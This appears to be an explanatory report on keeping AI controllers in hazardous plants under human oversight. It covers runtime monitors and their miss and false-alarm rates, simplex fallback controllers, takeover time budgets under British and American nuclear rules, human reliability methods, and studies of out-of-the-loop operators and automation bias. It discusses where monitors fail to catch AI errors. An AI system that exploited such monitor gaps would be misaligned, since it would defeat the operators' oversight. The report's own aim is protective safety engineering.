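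The monitors did better when Dario and colleagues deliberately degraded the pictures, but each missed most of the errors under at least one kind of damage. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the pictures. The picture monitor rejected every one, while the health monitor caught only about one error in 17. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39%, and the picture monitor caught fewer than one error in six.

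Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the method, so better ones may well improve on these figures. They judge that the current monitors reject too many images for safety-critical use. If each rejection meant a handover, the pilot would be flying two-fifths of the time, mostly unnecessarily.

### The envelope and the regions around it

A monitor needs a defined operational envelope to check against. According to Adelard, this envelope should lie inside both the safe region and the effective region. The hazard analysis defines the safe region, which covers the conditions in which the system stays safe. The effective region covers the conditions in which the supplier's specifications and tests show that the AI does its job well. The effective region is hard to define because an AI can behave erratically between test points.

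Suppose the tank in the slow cooling plant leaks. The envelope requires 80 tonnes in the tank, and the supplier has tested the AI down to 60. When the level falls to 75 tonnes, the plant has left the envelope but is still safe, and the AI still works. Adelard's scheme allows the AI to carry on and recover by itself if the level comes back up. For a function that could cause serious harm, a stricter rule is better, with an immediate handover at 80 tonnes. This would cause some unnecessary handovers, but a simple gauge can measure 80 tonnes far more reliably than anyone can say where the AI stops being effective.

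At 50 tonnes the AI is outside its effective region. It might open the valve fully and leave the liquid much too cold, which is safe but useless. Adelard compares this to a machine that is always stopped. A monitor should then alert the operator to take over, or equipment should move the valve to a known safe setting.

The system can also become unsafe while the AI is working correctly. If a fault raises the heater's power above what the cooling system can remove, the AI will correctly open the valve all the way, but the liquid will still get hotter. A health monitor would not detect this fault, so the environment monitor or the tank's temperature alarm has to.

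If the AI shuts the valve while the tank is half empty, the plant may soon be neither safe nor under effective control. Separate equipment should then trip the heater. The plant need not pass through these stages in order. A sudden sensor failure may take it straight from normal operation to this last stage without warning.

### A simple controller in reserve

If engineers can build a simple controller that does the job adequately, they can let it override the AI. This is the simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it began as a way to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. The design combines a high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller is used. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation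 Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to limit the AI's authority, so engineers do not have to verify everything the AI might do.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. In the fast cooling plant, the liquid warms by about 0.12 °C per second when the AI shuts the valve. It may warm by 2.4 °C if the safe controller takes 20 seconds to reopen the valve, and by a further 0.6 °C if the monitor checks only every 5 seconds. Since the limit is 10 °C above normal, the monitor must switch by the time the liquid is 7 °C above normal. If the valve took 90 seconds to open, no switching point would be early enough. In the slow plant, the same 25 seconds of delay would add about a hundredth of a degree.

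A controller's region of attraction is the set of conditions from which it can bring the system back. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the AI can have only as much freedom as the proven part of this region allows. They propose using several safe controllers and having the system choose among them as conditions change. Their design kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults, though controlling a robot that follows a path is much simpler than controlling a chemical process.

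A limiter is a milder version of the same idea, which leaves the AI in control but raises any cooling flow below the minimum to that minimum.

The safe controller should be simple and designed differently from the AI. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate learned components remain vulnerable to the same design faults, so a second copy of the AI could make the same mistake at the same moment. *GURU* reports that shared software faults are also the main common-cause concern with digital equipment in nuclear plants, where design diversity is the established defence. The monitor and safe controller should also use separate instruments from the AI. If the AI shut the valve because a thermometer read too low, a monitor and a safe controller that use the same thermometer will not correct the mistake.

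The design's main weakness is that it cannot help with jobs such as reading weld images, because complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, as Dario and colleagues note. The monitor has the same problem, since a conventional program that could tell when the AI had wrongly judged a weld sound could probably inspect the weld itself. Adelard accepts that some systems may need another AI, perhaps a simpler one, to monitor them.

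The fallback must then be a safe action, such as stopping the waste-sorting line, or, if the work must continue, a person who can both notice the error and do the job.

### When people do the detecting

Adelard breaks human detection into steps, shown here with the slow cooling plant. A technician on a routine round feels that a pipe is hotter than usual. This is problem detection, a suspicion that something may be wrong, and it depends heavily on experience. If the technician has no authority to act, the next step is to tell someone who does. The control room operator checks the second thermometer and finds that the AI has been using a false reading, which confirms the error. An engineer then traces the false reading to a loose connection, which explains it. The operator contains the error by taking the valve out of the AI's control, and the maintenance team corrects it by repairing the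 connection and securing it so that it cannot work loose again.

Every step and every message between people takes time, so the calculation of the time available should include these delays. Adelard also expects some investigations to find nothing wrong, but still wants operators to report their suspicions.

Adelard's list puts explaining an error before containing it. That order suits an office tool, but operators of a hazardous plant should usually contain the error first. The loose connection may take an hour to find, and an engineer may never discover why a neural network misread a picture. Taking the valve out of the AI's control is safe whether or not the suspected error is real, so an operator should be free to do it before anyone has explained or even confirmed the error.

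These steps can begin only if someone notices something odd. In Adelard's medical terms, a flaw in the data or algorithm causes a pathology, which may or may not produce a symptom that people can see. A wrong but highly plausible output produces no symptom. People and monitors detect errors by comparing an output with something else, such as a limit, another instrument or what they expect. A wrong answer that falls where right answers usually fall can be detected only by comparing it with the correct answer.

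Most welds are sound, so an inspector has no reason to look twice when the AI wrongly calls one sound. Similarly, if a thermometer stuck at the normal temperature, the AI would receive a steady, normal reading and display it to the operator while the liquid heated up. Gradual drift is also hard to notice, and Chambers found in the factory-vehicle study that such risks often go undetected until a potentially critical incident.

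Because an AI can fail without showing symptoms, dutyholders have to check for failures even when nobody suspects one. They can fit a second instrument of a different type, have people recheck a random sample of the AI's results, or slip in test cases with known answers, such as a radiograph of a weld with a known crack.

### Eleven requests and one fault

Suppose an AI develops one fault per 10,000 hours. A monitor checks it every hour and asks the operator to take over whenever it finds a fault. The monitor has a 95% chance of detecting the fault and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks when nothing is wrong, which most engineers would consider good performance.

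In 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, the monitor makes 10,000 checks. It raises about 10 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 genuine ones. The share of requests that are genuine is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 10), or about 9%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Share of requests that are genuine |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The monitor detects every fault | 9% |
| False alarms fall to 1 in 10,000 checks | 49% |
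| The AI develops a fault only once in 100,000 hours | 1% |
| The monitor checks every minute, with the same false-alarm rate per check | 0.2% |

Detecting a larger share of faults barely changes how likely a handover request is to be genuine. A more reliable AI makes each request less likely to be genuine, because real faults are rarer. Checking more often finds faults sooner but also causes many more false alarms, unless engineers make each check less likely to raise one.

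About ten in eleven handover requests are false. If five crews share the work equally, each receives about two requests in those 14 months and a genuine one only about every six years. A crew could therefore reasonably investigate before taking over, but this uses some of the time available. After several false alarms, the crew may investigate less carefully or delay investigating, though only experiments can show how often people do this.

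Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two positive checks in a row. If false alarms were random, 99% of the remaining requests would be genuine, but the share falls to 15% if half the false alarms repeat at the next check, as can happen when a lens is still dirty an hour later. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) reports a related problem with a space launcher, where just counting the stretches of unfamiliar data could produce too many false alarms. Waiting for a second check also means that a fault in the slow plant could go unreported for two hours. That is acceptable with a full tank, but too long if the tank holds only 20 tonnes and reaches its limit in 70 minutes.

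The first response is more dependable if it doesn't require anyone to believe the alarm. In the slow plant, the monitor could trigger a limiter that opens the valve to a safe minimum, then alert the operator, who would have time to investigate. Each false alarm would waste some cooling water. If the only safe response were to trip a reactor, the same monitor would cause about ten needless trips in 14 months, and its designers would have to make it far more selective before connecting it.

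## How much time do people have, and how is it shown to be enough?

After a monitor, an alarm or a technician flags a possible problem, people have to finish taking over before the plant reaches a dangerous condition. To check that they have enough time, safety engineers calculate how long the plant can go without help, subtract the time that detection and equipment take, and compare the remainder with the time people need.

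### The time budget

The process safety time runs from the failure to the harm it will cause if nothing and nobody intervenes. It depends on the plant, not on the staff. Some of it passes before there is any sign of trouble. Some must remain at the end, because valves take time to move and the plant takes time to respond. People have the rest:

time available = process safety time − detection delay − plant response time

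The time required is what people need to notice the sign, diagnose the problem, decide what to do and do it, including any walking and telephoning. A takeover can succeed only if

time required < time available

The margin is the time available minus the time required. The detection delay ends when the alarm sounds or some other sign appears. If the operator then takes five minutes to notice the alarm, those minutes are part of the time required, and an analyst who doesn't account for them in either figure will overstate the margin.

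The process safety time for the two invented cooling plants follows from the heat balance. Warming one kilogram of the liquid by 1 °C takes about 4.18 kilojoules, so warming the slow plant's 100 tonnes by 10 °C takes 4.18 million kilojoules. The 200-kilowatt heater supplies that in 20,900 seconds, which is 348 minutes or 5.8 hours. Warming the fast plant's 2 tonnes by the same amount takes 83,600 kilojoules, which its 1-megawatt heater supplies in 84 seconds.

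If an alarm in the fast plant sounds after 10 seconds and the valve takes 20 seconds to reopen, the operator has 54 seconds to act. If someone in the slow plant gets the first sign after 30 minutes and the cooling takes 20 minutes to take effect, they have 298 minutes.

These calculations assume that the liquid is well mixed, but a hot spot near the heater would reach the limit sooner. Designers should also use the worst conditions that the operational envelope allows. If the AI is allowed to run the slow plant with as little as 80 tonnes in the tank, the process safety time is 4.6 hours instead of 5.8.

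### Where the 30 minutes come from

The best-known time rule in nuclear plants gives operators 30 minutes before safety depends on them, far longer than the roughly ten seconds that rules for automated cars allow a driver. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, explains the two British principles behind it. Under principle ESS.8, safety systems should start automatically in any fast-acting fault, typically one that needs a response in less than 30 minutes. Under ESS.9, if a safety system will later need human support, the dutyholder should show that the system can run unaided for long enough, which the supporting text puts at approximately 30 minutes.

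ONR describes the 30-minute figure as a design principle, and it was not derived from timing operators. ONR acknowledges that the real time needed depends on the event and the plant. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. Because designers can't count on anyone to act for 30 minutes, they have to make the safety systems big enough to handle the event without human action, for example by providing more cooling water.

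The guide also sets out how to check a claim that operators will act. Timing starts when the operator receives the indication. The dutyholder conservatively estimates how long the crew will take to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. It can then count on manual action from 30 minutes, or later if the estimate is longer. The crew must finish before the latest time the safety system can start and still make the plant safe.

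Suppose a temperature alarm in the slow plant sounds 240 minutes after the valve shuts, and the dutyholder can count on manual action from 270 minutes. If opening the valve takes 10 minutes, the crew finishes at 280 minutes, before the last useful moment at 328. But if diagnosis takes 90 minutes on a conservative estimate, the crew finishes at 340 minutes, which is too late.

Operators may act before the 30 minutes are up, for instance to start a safety system early or restore one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly to a real demand. This restriction is useful when someone takes over from an AI, because a person who misreads the situation cannot cancel the trip.

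Work away from the control room takes longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 60 minutes as an example minimum for such work. ONR has no equivalent figure, but if the control room directs the work, ONR expects at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the task itself.

ONR accepts shorter times in some cases. A crane driver, for example, is already concentrating on the load, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right response is always to stop. A worker who watches the waste-sorting line and can press a stop button is in much the same position. A supervisor who has watched an AI run smoothly for weeks usually is not, because they must work out what the AI was doing before choosing a response.

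When the clock starts matters more for AI than for most equipment. The Western European regulators' association, WENRA, counts its 30 minutes from the initiating event. Britain's new draft principles, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, also count from the fault and allow exceptions that the dutyholder can justify. Consultation on the draft closed on 18 September and the final version is due in December, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

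In the slow plant, where the alarm comes at 240 minutes, a 30-minute period counted from the fault would end three and a half hours before anyone knew of the problem. A design could satisfy that wording and still leave the crew no time to think. Another principle in the draft largely closes this gap. Under it, ONR would expect designers to allow for the time and information that people monitoring automation need to understand the situation when it fails and they take over.

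None of these 30-minute figures is law. British law requires the dutyholder to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and the legally binding conditions of a nuclear site licence require suitable and sufficient safety mechanisms. ONR intends the principles as guidance for inspectors, not as design standards, but it strongly expects new plants to follow the 30-minute principle as far as is reasonably practicable. An existing plant that departs from it needs a robust ALARP argument.

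### The American approach

The American Nuclear Society publishes a standard on the same subject, ANSI/ANS-58.8. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes the 1984 edition as a set of simple timing requirements for use early in design. Engineers used them to decide whether an operator could start a safety system or it had to start automatically. The next edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), specified times that a design had to meet before its safety analysis could rely on an operator to act.

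The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to calculate, validate and keep track of the times. The society reaffirmed it in October 2024. It is a voluntary industry standard unless a regulation or licence requires a plant to follow it.

The US regulator, NRC, sets no single waiting time. Its reviewers use a method attached to the human factors chapter of its *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, last revised in December 2016. There, NRC (2016) accepts the 1994 standard's way of breaking a task into steps but warns that the standard's time intervals may be inaccurate because they were validated with analogue controls.

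The method starts with an analysis in which the applicant calculates the time available from the plant's behaviour and adds up the time required for each step, from acknowledging an alarm to checking that a valve has opened. The applicant must assume the minimum permitted staff and count only the alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the event. For an AI failure, the applicant should exclude any display that depends on the AI.

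The applicant then justifies a margin, which can be the longest time anyone would need to recover from a single credible mistake. If the margin is under 30 minutes, the NRC looks more closely and expects at least two methods of checking the estimates. The NRC's 30 minutes are spare time after the work is done, whereas the British 30 minutes come before anyone is relied on to start it.

People who did not do the analysis then check it. Finally, all the crews carry out the task in real time on a full simulator of the plant. Their mean time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. If the crews fail, the applicant has to change the design and should consider automation. A plant that passes must keep checking that its operators can still do the task.

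For the slow plant, suppose the estimate is 55 minutes, the margin is 30 minutes, and five crews take 15, 25, 40, 65 and 110 minutes. Their mean is 51 minutes, which passes. If the first sign comes after 30 minutes, 298 minutes are available, which is enough for even the slowest crew plus the margin. If the alarm comes after 240 minutes, only 88 minutes are available. The slowest crew is then far too late, and the 65-minute crew also fails because it needs 95 minutes with the margin.

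NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published in 2007, distinguishes between feasible and reliable tasks in work outside the control room during a fire. A task is feasible if people can do it in time. A crew can show this by succeeding in one attempt out of three, but for the task to be reliable, different crews must succeed nearly every time, under somewhat different conditions.

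A demonstration in calm conditions can leave out things that would slow people down in a real event. The NRC lists locked doors, stiff handwheels, poor radios, smoke, and differences in people's strength and reactions to pressure. Extra time has to cover whatever the demonstration cannot include. In one exercise, an expert panel considered a task assumed to take 32 minutes in a demonstration, and the time they added brought the total to between 43 and 60 minutes. The panel settled on making the time available at least twice the demonstrated time.

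Both NRC documents are guidance, and applicants may propose another method to the reviewers. NRC states that reports in the fire document's series do not create legal requirements.

### Alarms in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries often rely on an operator to answer an alarm. Their alarm standards, ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart IEC 62682, use the word "alarm" only for something that needs a timely response, so engineers have to decide what the operator should do about each alarm and how long they have to do it. ONR's *Glossary of terms* (2026) defines an alarm more broadly, requiring only that a plant condition has reached a preset limit.

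Many companies then use layer of protection analysis, in which they give each safeguard a rough failure rate. By convention, they assume that an operator responding to an alarm fails one time in ten. To claim even this modest reliability, a company has to show that the alarm is independent of the original failure, the response is simple and familiar, and there is enough time. Companies set their own minimum for the time available, commonly between 10 and 30 minutes.

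The slow plant's temperature alarm could meet these conditions if it has its own thermometer and the operator has instructions to open the valve by hand. A message that the AI's confidence has dropped would not count as an alarm until someone had decided how the operator should respond.

### Turning time into a failure probability

A time rule only determines whether a task passes, while human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at it. Analysts generally use realistic times in this analysis, and ONR does not require them to assume the 30-minute wait when they estimate the probabilities of accidents.

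The oldest widely used method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for NRC. NRC reproduces its tables in a training course. One of them gives the probability that a control room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event some time after a compelling signal:

| Time since the signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
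| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,500 minutes (about a day) | 1 in 100,000 |

The curve is based largely on expert judgement. The handbook gives wide uncertainty ranges, so the value at 30 minutes could be ten times higher or lower. The table covers only diagnosis, so analysts add the chance of a mistake in carrying out the response.

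On this curve, failure is certain during the first minute, so the operator of the fast plant, who has 54 seconds, cannot succeed. The operator of the slow plant has 298 minutes, which corresponds to a failure probability of around 3 in 100,000, but only if the operator gets a compelling signal at the start.

SPAR-H, which NRC published in 2005, is quicker to use. The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both, and then rates the conditions that affect performance, as NRC explains in its step-by-step guidance. Diagnosis starts with a failure probability of 1 in 100 and action with 1 in 1,000. The analyst multiplies these by a factor for each condition, and time is one of the conditions:

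| Time for diagnosis | Multiplier | Time for action | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough | Failure is certain | Not enough | Failure is certain |
| About two-thirds of the normal need | 10 | Just enough | 10 |
| Normal | 1 | Some to spare | 1 |
| Up to twice the normal need, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | At least 5 times the need | 0.1 |
| More than twice the normal need, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | At least 50 times the need | 0.01 |

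When 298 minutes are available for a diagnosis that normally takes half an hour, the diagnosis gets the lowest multiplier and its failure probability falls to 1 in 10,000. The steps between multipliers are coarse, so an analyst who rates the available time as normal instead of more than double the normal time raises that probability a hundredfold.

*The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) traces IDHEAS, NRC's newer family of methods, to a 2006 instruction to work towards a single method, or at least to advise on which method to use when. IDHEAS distinguishes between failures where people do everything right but finish late and failures where they make a mistake that extra time would not have prevented.

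To find the chance of finishing late, the analyst treats the time available and the time required as uncertain, draws up a probability distribution for each, and calculates how often the second exceeds the first. If P<sub>t</sub> is the chance of being late and P<sub>c</sub> is the chance of a mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, then

probability of failure = 1 − (1 − P<sub>t</sub>)(1 − P<sub>c</sub>)

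This suits a handover from AI better than a single curve does, because the time before anyone sees a sign that the AI has failed may be the least certain part of the time budget.

### The slow plant worked through

Suppose the median response time in the slow plant is 40 minutes from the first sign, so half of all responses take longer. A few take much longer, perhaps because the engineer doesn't answer the telephone or the crew pursues the wrong explanation. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this lopsided shape. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a method that draws on operator experiments and also uses the median response time.

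With a median of 40 minutes and a spread (sigma) of 0.8, about two-thirds of responses take between 18 and 89 minutes, and one in 20 takes more than 149 minutes. The chance of being late depends on how many standard deviations the time available is above the median on a logarithmic scale, which is ln(time available ÷ median) ÷ sigma. If the first sign comes after 30 minutes, 298 minutes are available, and the result is ln(298 ÷ 40) ÷ 0.8, or about 2.5. About 0.6% of a bell curve's area is beyond that point, which is the chance of being late.

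| Circumstances | Time available | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| First sign after 30 minutes | 298 minutes | 0.6% |
| The same, but people typically need 80 minutes | 298 minutes | 5% |
| First sign after 240 minutes | 88 minutes | 16% |
| First sign after 30 minutes, with the tank drained to 20 tonnes | 20 minutes | 81% |

In the third, hypothetical case, the plant relies on a temperature alarm set 7 °C above normal. The liquid warms by only 1.7 °C an hour, so the alarm would take about four hours to sound. Another hour's delay would raise the chance of being late from 16% to 67%. ONR recommends testing for such cliff edges, where a foreseeable delay suddenly makes the outcome much worse.

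Detection time also varies from one failure to the next. If the first sign comes after 30 minutes in nine failures out of ten and after 240 minutes in the tenth, the overall chance that the crew acts too late is about 2%. Three-quarters of that comes from the failures detected at 240 minutes. An earlier alarm would therefore help more than training the crew to diagnose the fault a few minutes faster. If the crew also has a 1% chance of making a mistake that more time would not fix, the total chance of failure is about 3%.

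The fire panel's rule of doubling the demonstrated time looks less safe on these figures. If people typically take 40 minutes and have 80, they will be late 19% of the time. Doubling reduces this to 1% only if response times vary little (a sigma of about 0.3). Such consistency may be realistic for a rehearsed task with a written procedure, but it is optimistic for a fault that the crew has to diagnose.

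The three methods also disagree. With an early sign, the chance of being late is 0.6%, roughly 200 times the THERP figure and 60 times the SPAR-H figure for the same 298 minutes. This is partly because the methods measure different things, since the 40 minutes cover the whole response and not just the diagnosis. The rest of the difference comes from assumptions about how often people take a very long time. A safety case that quotes one of these numbers should show how it changes with the assumptions.

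The assumptions hardly matter in the fast plant, where operators have 54 seconds to respond. Even if practice cut the typical response time to 40 seconds, with the same spread, they would be late more than a third of the time.

### What tests can prove

The dutyholder could try to measure the failure rate by staging AI failures on a simulator and counting how often crews respond too late. If crews were late 1% of the time, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 trials. The dutyholder therefore needs 299 trials with no late responses to show, with 95% confidence, that crews are late less than 1% of the time. One late response raises the number of trials needed to 473. To show a rate below 0.1%, crews would have to succeed 2,995 times in a row.

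Few plants could run 299 trials. With five crews and one exercise per crew each month, they would take about five years. The trials would also have to be independent and realistic, but a crew that has already dealt with the same failure several times will recognise it, and a crew in a simulator expects something to go wrong.

The NRC's rule that every crew must succeed is a useful check but weak statistical evidence. If five crews each try the task once and all succeed, the dutyholder can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 45%.

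Response times are more informative than a count of passes, because a crew that finishes with two minutes to spare is a warning even though it succeeded. The five crews in the earlier example took between 15 and 110 minutes, which fits a median of 40 minutes and a sigma of 0.8. But five results give only a very rough estimate of the spread. Even if the median is exactly right, the true sigma could reasonably be anywhere between about 0.5 and 2.3. If the first sign comes after 30 minutes, the chance of being late is therefore between almost zero and 19%.

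Tests are better at exposing a bad arrangement than at proving a good one. If two of the five crews are late, the dutyholder has found an important problem with little effort. If none is late, the argument that crews have enough time must still rest mainly on a large margin, a simple task and another safeguard in case the crew fails. Takeover experiments with crews and drivers provide further evidence.

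### Do the methods fit AI faults?

Analysts developed these methods mainly for faults that engineers could describe beforehand, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump. Crews train for such events, follow written procedures and know what the alarms mean. The NRC, for example, built one version of IDHEAS for events inside the plant while the reactor is at power.

Bye thinks most modern methods will still work because they start from the person's role, which matters more than the technology behind the display. He also doubts that AI will create kinds of human failure that ordinary automation has not. This is persuasive where the AI's failure produces a familiar plant problem. If a tank overheats because a valve was shut, the operator's response is the same whether an AI or a PID controller shut it.

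It is less persuasive where people have to judge the AI itself. Adelard wrote in ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) that the opacity of machine learning makes its malfunctions "mysterious". A crew may then spend an hour looking for a cause that it cannot find, which makes the slowest responses even slower. Simulator tests cannot settle whether people have enough time, because even 299 successes cover only the kinds of failure that someone thought to stage.

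The THERP curve has a more basic problem with silent faults. It measures time from a compelling signal, and a plausible wrong answer may never produce one. SPAR-H can mislead by letting extra time offset a misleading display. An analyst would multiply the chance of a failed diagnosis by 50 for the display, raising it from 1% to 50%. If there is also plenty of time, a multiplier of 0.01 lowers it to 0.5%. But an operator whose thermometer is stuck at the normal temperature is no more likely to notice the fault after five hours than after five minutes, unless something else contradicts the reading.

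IDHEAS gives analysts more factors for describing an AI failure. Those in NRC's version for assessing events include how familiar the situation is, how reliable the information is and how transparent the system is to the staff. An analyst can describe an AI failure quite well with these, but the numerical estimates are harder to justify because there is so little experience of operators catching AI failures in real plants. Bye asks whether people will still be able to step in after long periods of only monitoring. Until there are better data, analysts should assume a longer typical response time and a wider spread than for a familiar fault.

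Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by changing the task. NRC suggests that crews may need symptom-based procedures for events that are particularly hard to diagnose. In the slow plant, such a procedure might require the operator to take the valve out of the AI's control and open it whenever the temperature alarm sounds, whatever the cause. The crew could practise this as an ordinary plant task. If the typical response time fell from 40 minutes to 15, with the same spread, the chance of being late after a 240-minute delay would fall from 16% to about 1.3%.

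## How well do people take over in practice?

Crews need this kind of practice because automation removes much of the practice they once got from running the plant themselves. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about process plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Later evidence supports much of it, but most of the experiments tested students, and the few studies of licensed crews are harder to interpret.

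### The hardest tasks and the least practice

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when something goes wrong. The process is probably behaving abnormally by then, so Bainbridge reasons that the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but automation makes both less likely.

Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After months of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. In the slow cooling plant, someone who has not set the valve by hand for a year might open it too far, then close it too far. As the temperature swings, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong.

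Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. The same could happen with diagnosis if an AI does most of it.

An operator also needs time to build an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the slow plant, half an hour would use about a tenth of the 298 minutes available after an early sign, but the operator of the fast plant has only 54 seconds. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge concludes that the response must be automatic, whatever it costs, and that the process should not be built if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences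 of failure would be unacceptable.

Monitoring is itself hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Control room staff also do other work and talk to each other, so the half-hour limit is more useful as a warning when designing their jobs than as a measure of their attention.

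Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the cooling pipes in the slow plant gradually clog. The AI opens the valve a little further each week, and the temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open. The operator then takes over a plant with no spare cooling, after weeks of normal temperature readings. Bainbridge recommends that the automation monitor its own controls for unusual movements, such as a valve that keeps opening further.

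### Experiments on being out of the loop

Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they only watch while automation controls the system. Endsley and Kiris studied the effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise, and then made it fail. After the failure, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People who kept more control of the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the change from actively working things out to passively receiving the results.

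In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber examined which parts of a task cause problems when automated, using simulations with 30 people and several automation failures. Having the machine carry out actions helped most while everything worked, but people who no longer did this themselves recovered worse when the automation failed. Automating the choice between options was associated with lower workload and better awareness.

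The lumberjack effect is the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves routine performance but makes things worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues report that their earlier pooled results from 18 experiments supported both predictions.

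The evidence on failures is weaker than the evidence on routine performance. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down. Five found worse recovery with more automation, three found practically no relationship and one found better recovery. The average rank correlation was −0.34, on a scale where −1 means that recovery always got worse as automation increased and 0 means no consistent relationship. Routine performance tended to improve with more automation, with an average correlation of +0.51.

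The correlation with recovery was much stronger, at −0.90, where experimenters compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected an action. In Adelard's terms, this is roughly the step from information to advice. This step would matter to designers, but the figure seems to rest on only two experiments, and Endsley and Kaber's results on choosing between options suggest the opposite. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. They did not risk losing a licence, and few had more than brief training in the task.

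### Licensed crews in a simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews on realistic procedures in a full simulator of the plant, with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose as automation increased, although the prediction was that it would fall. More automation did not reduce their workload as expected, and it did not make them worse at handling failures.

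Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the prediction. The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenario, a relief valve failed to close but the procedure system kept working. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that is little evidence of how the crew would do if the aid itself were wrong. The awareness measure had a similar weakness, because crews were asked how important various plant measurements were, and a crew can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

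There were also only eight crews in each condition. If more automation caused serious trouble for one crew in five, there would still be a 17% chance of seeing none in eight crews. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for complex workplaces, and they are right as far as AI failure is concerned. The experiment is better evidence on whether helpful automation weakens a crew's response to ordinary plant faults, and in this case it apparently did not. Jamieson and Skraaning had already come to doubt the predictive value of such general models after twenty years of realistic simulator studies.

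The Halden laboratory has since turned to automation failures. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, separates elementary failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from systemic ones. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but rely on a faulty sensor, operate outside the conditions its designers assumed, or conflict with another automatic system. For example, it would be a systemic failure if an AI shut a cooling valve because a thermometer read too low.

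The Halden experiments test operators one at a time on a simulator of a small modular reactor to see how systemic failures affect them and what might help. IFE (2025), the institute that runs the laboratory, listed a second experiment in the series on the programme of its May 2025 meeting. Testing operators alone makes it easier to see how the automation affects each of them, but leaves out the colleagues who might catch a mistake.

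### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a radiographer overlooks a cracked weld that the AI has cleared. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, an operator in the slow plant might close the valve because the AI advised it, even though the second thermometer showed the liquid getting hotter.

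Stein draws mainly on medicine, which has the most controlled research on the subject. In one randomised study, clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed written cases with the help of an AI model. The researchers deliberately biased the model for some cases and added explanations to some of its answers. The changes in accuracy, compared with clinicians working unaided, were:

| AI advice | Change in accuracy |
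|---|---|
| Accurate | Up 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points |
| Biased, without an explanation | Down 11.3 points |
| Biased, with an explanation | Down 9.1 points |

The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant, so the explanations gave little or no protection.

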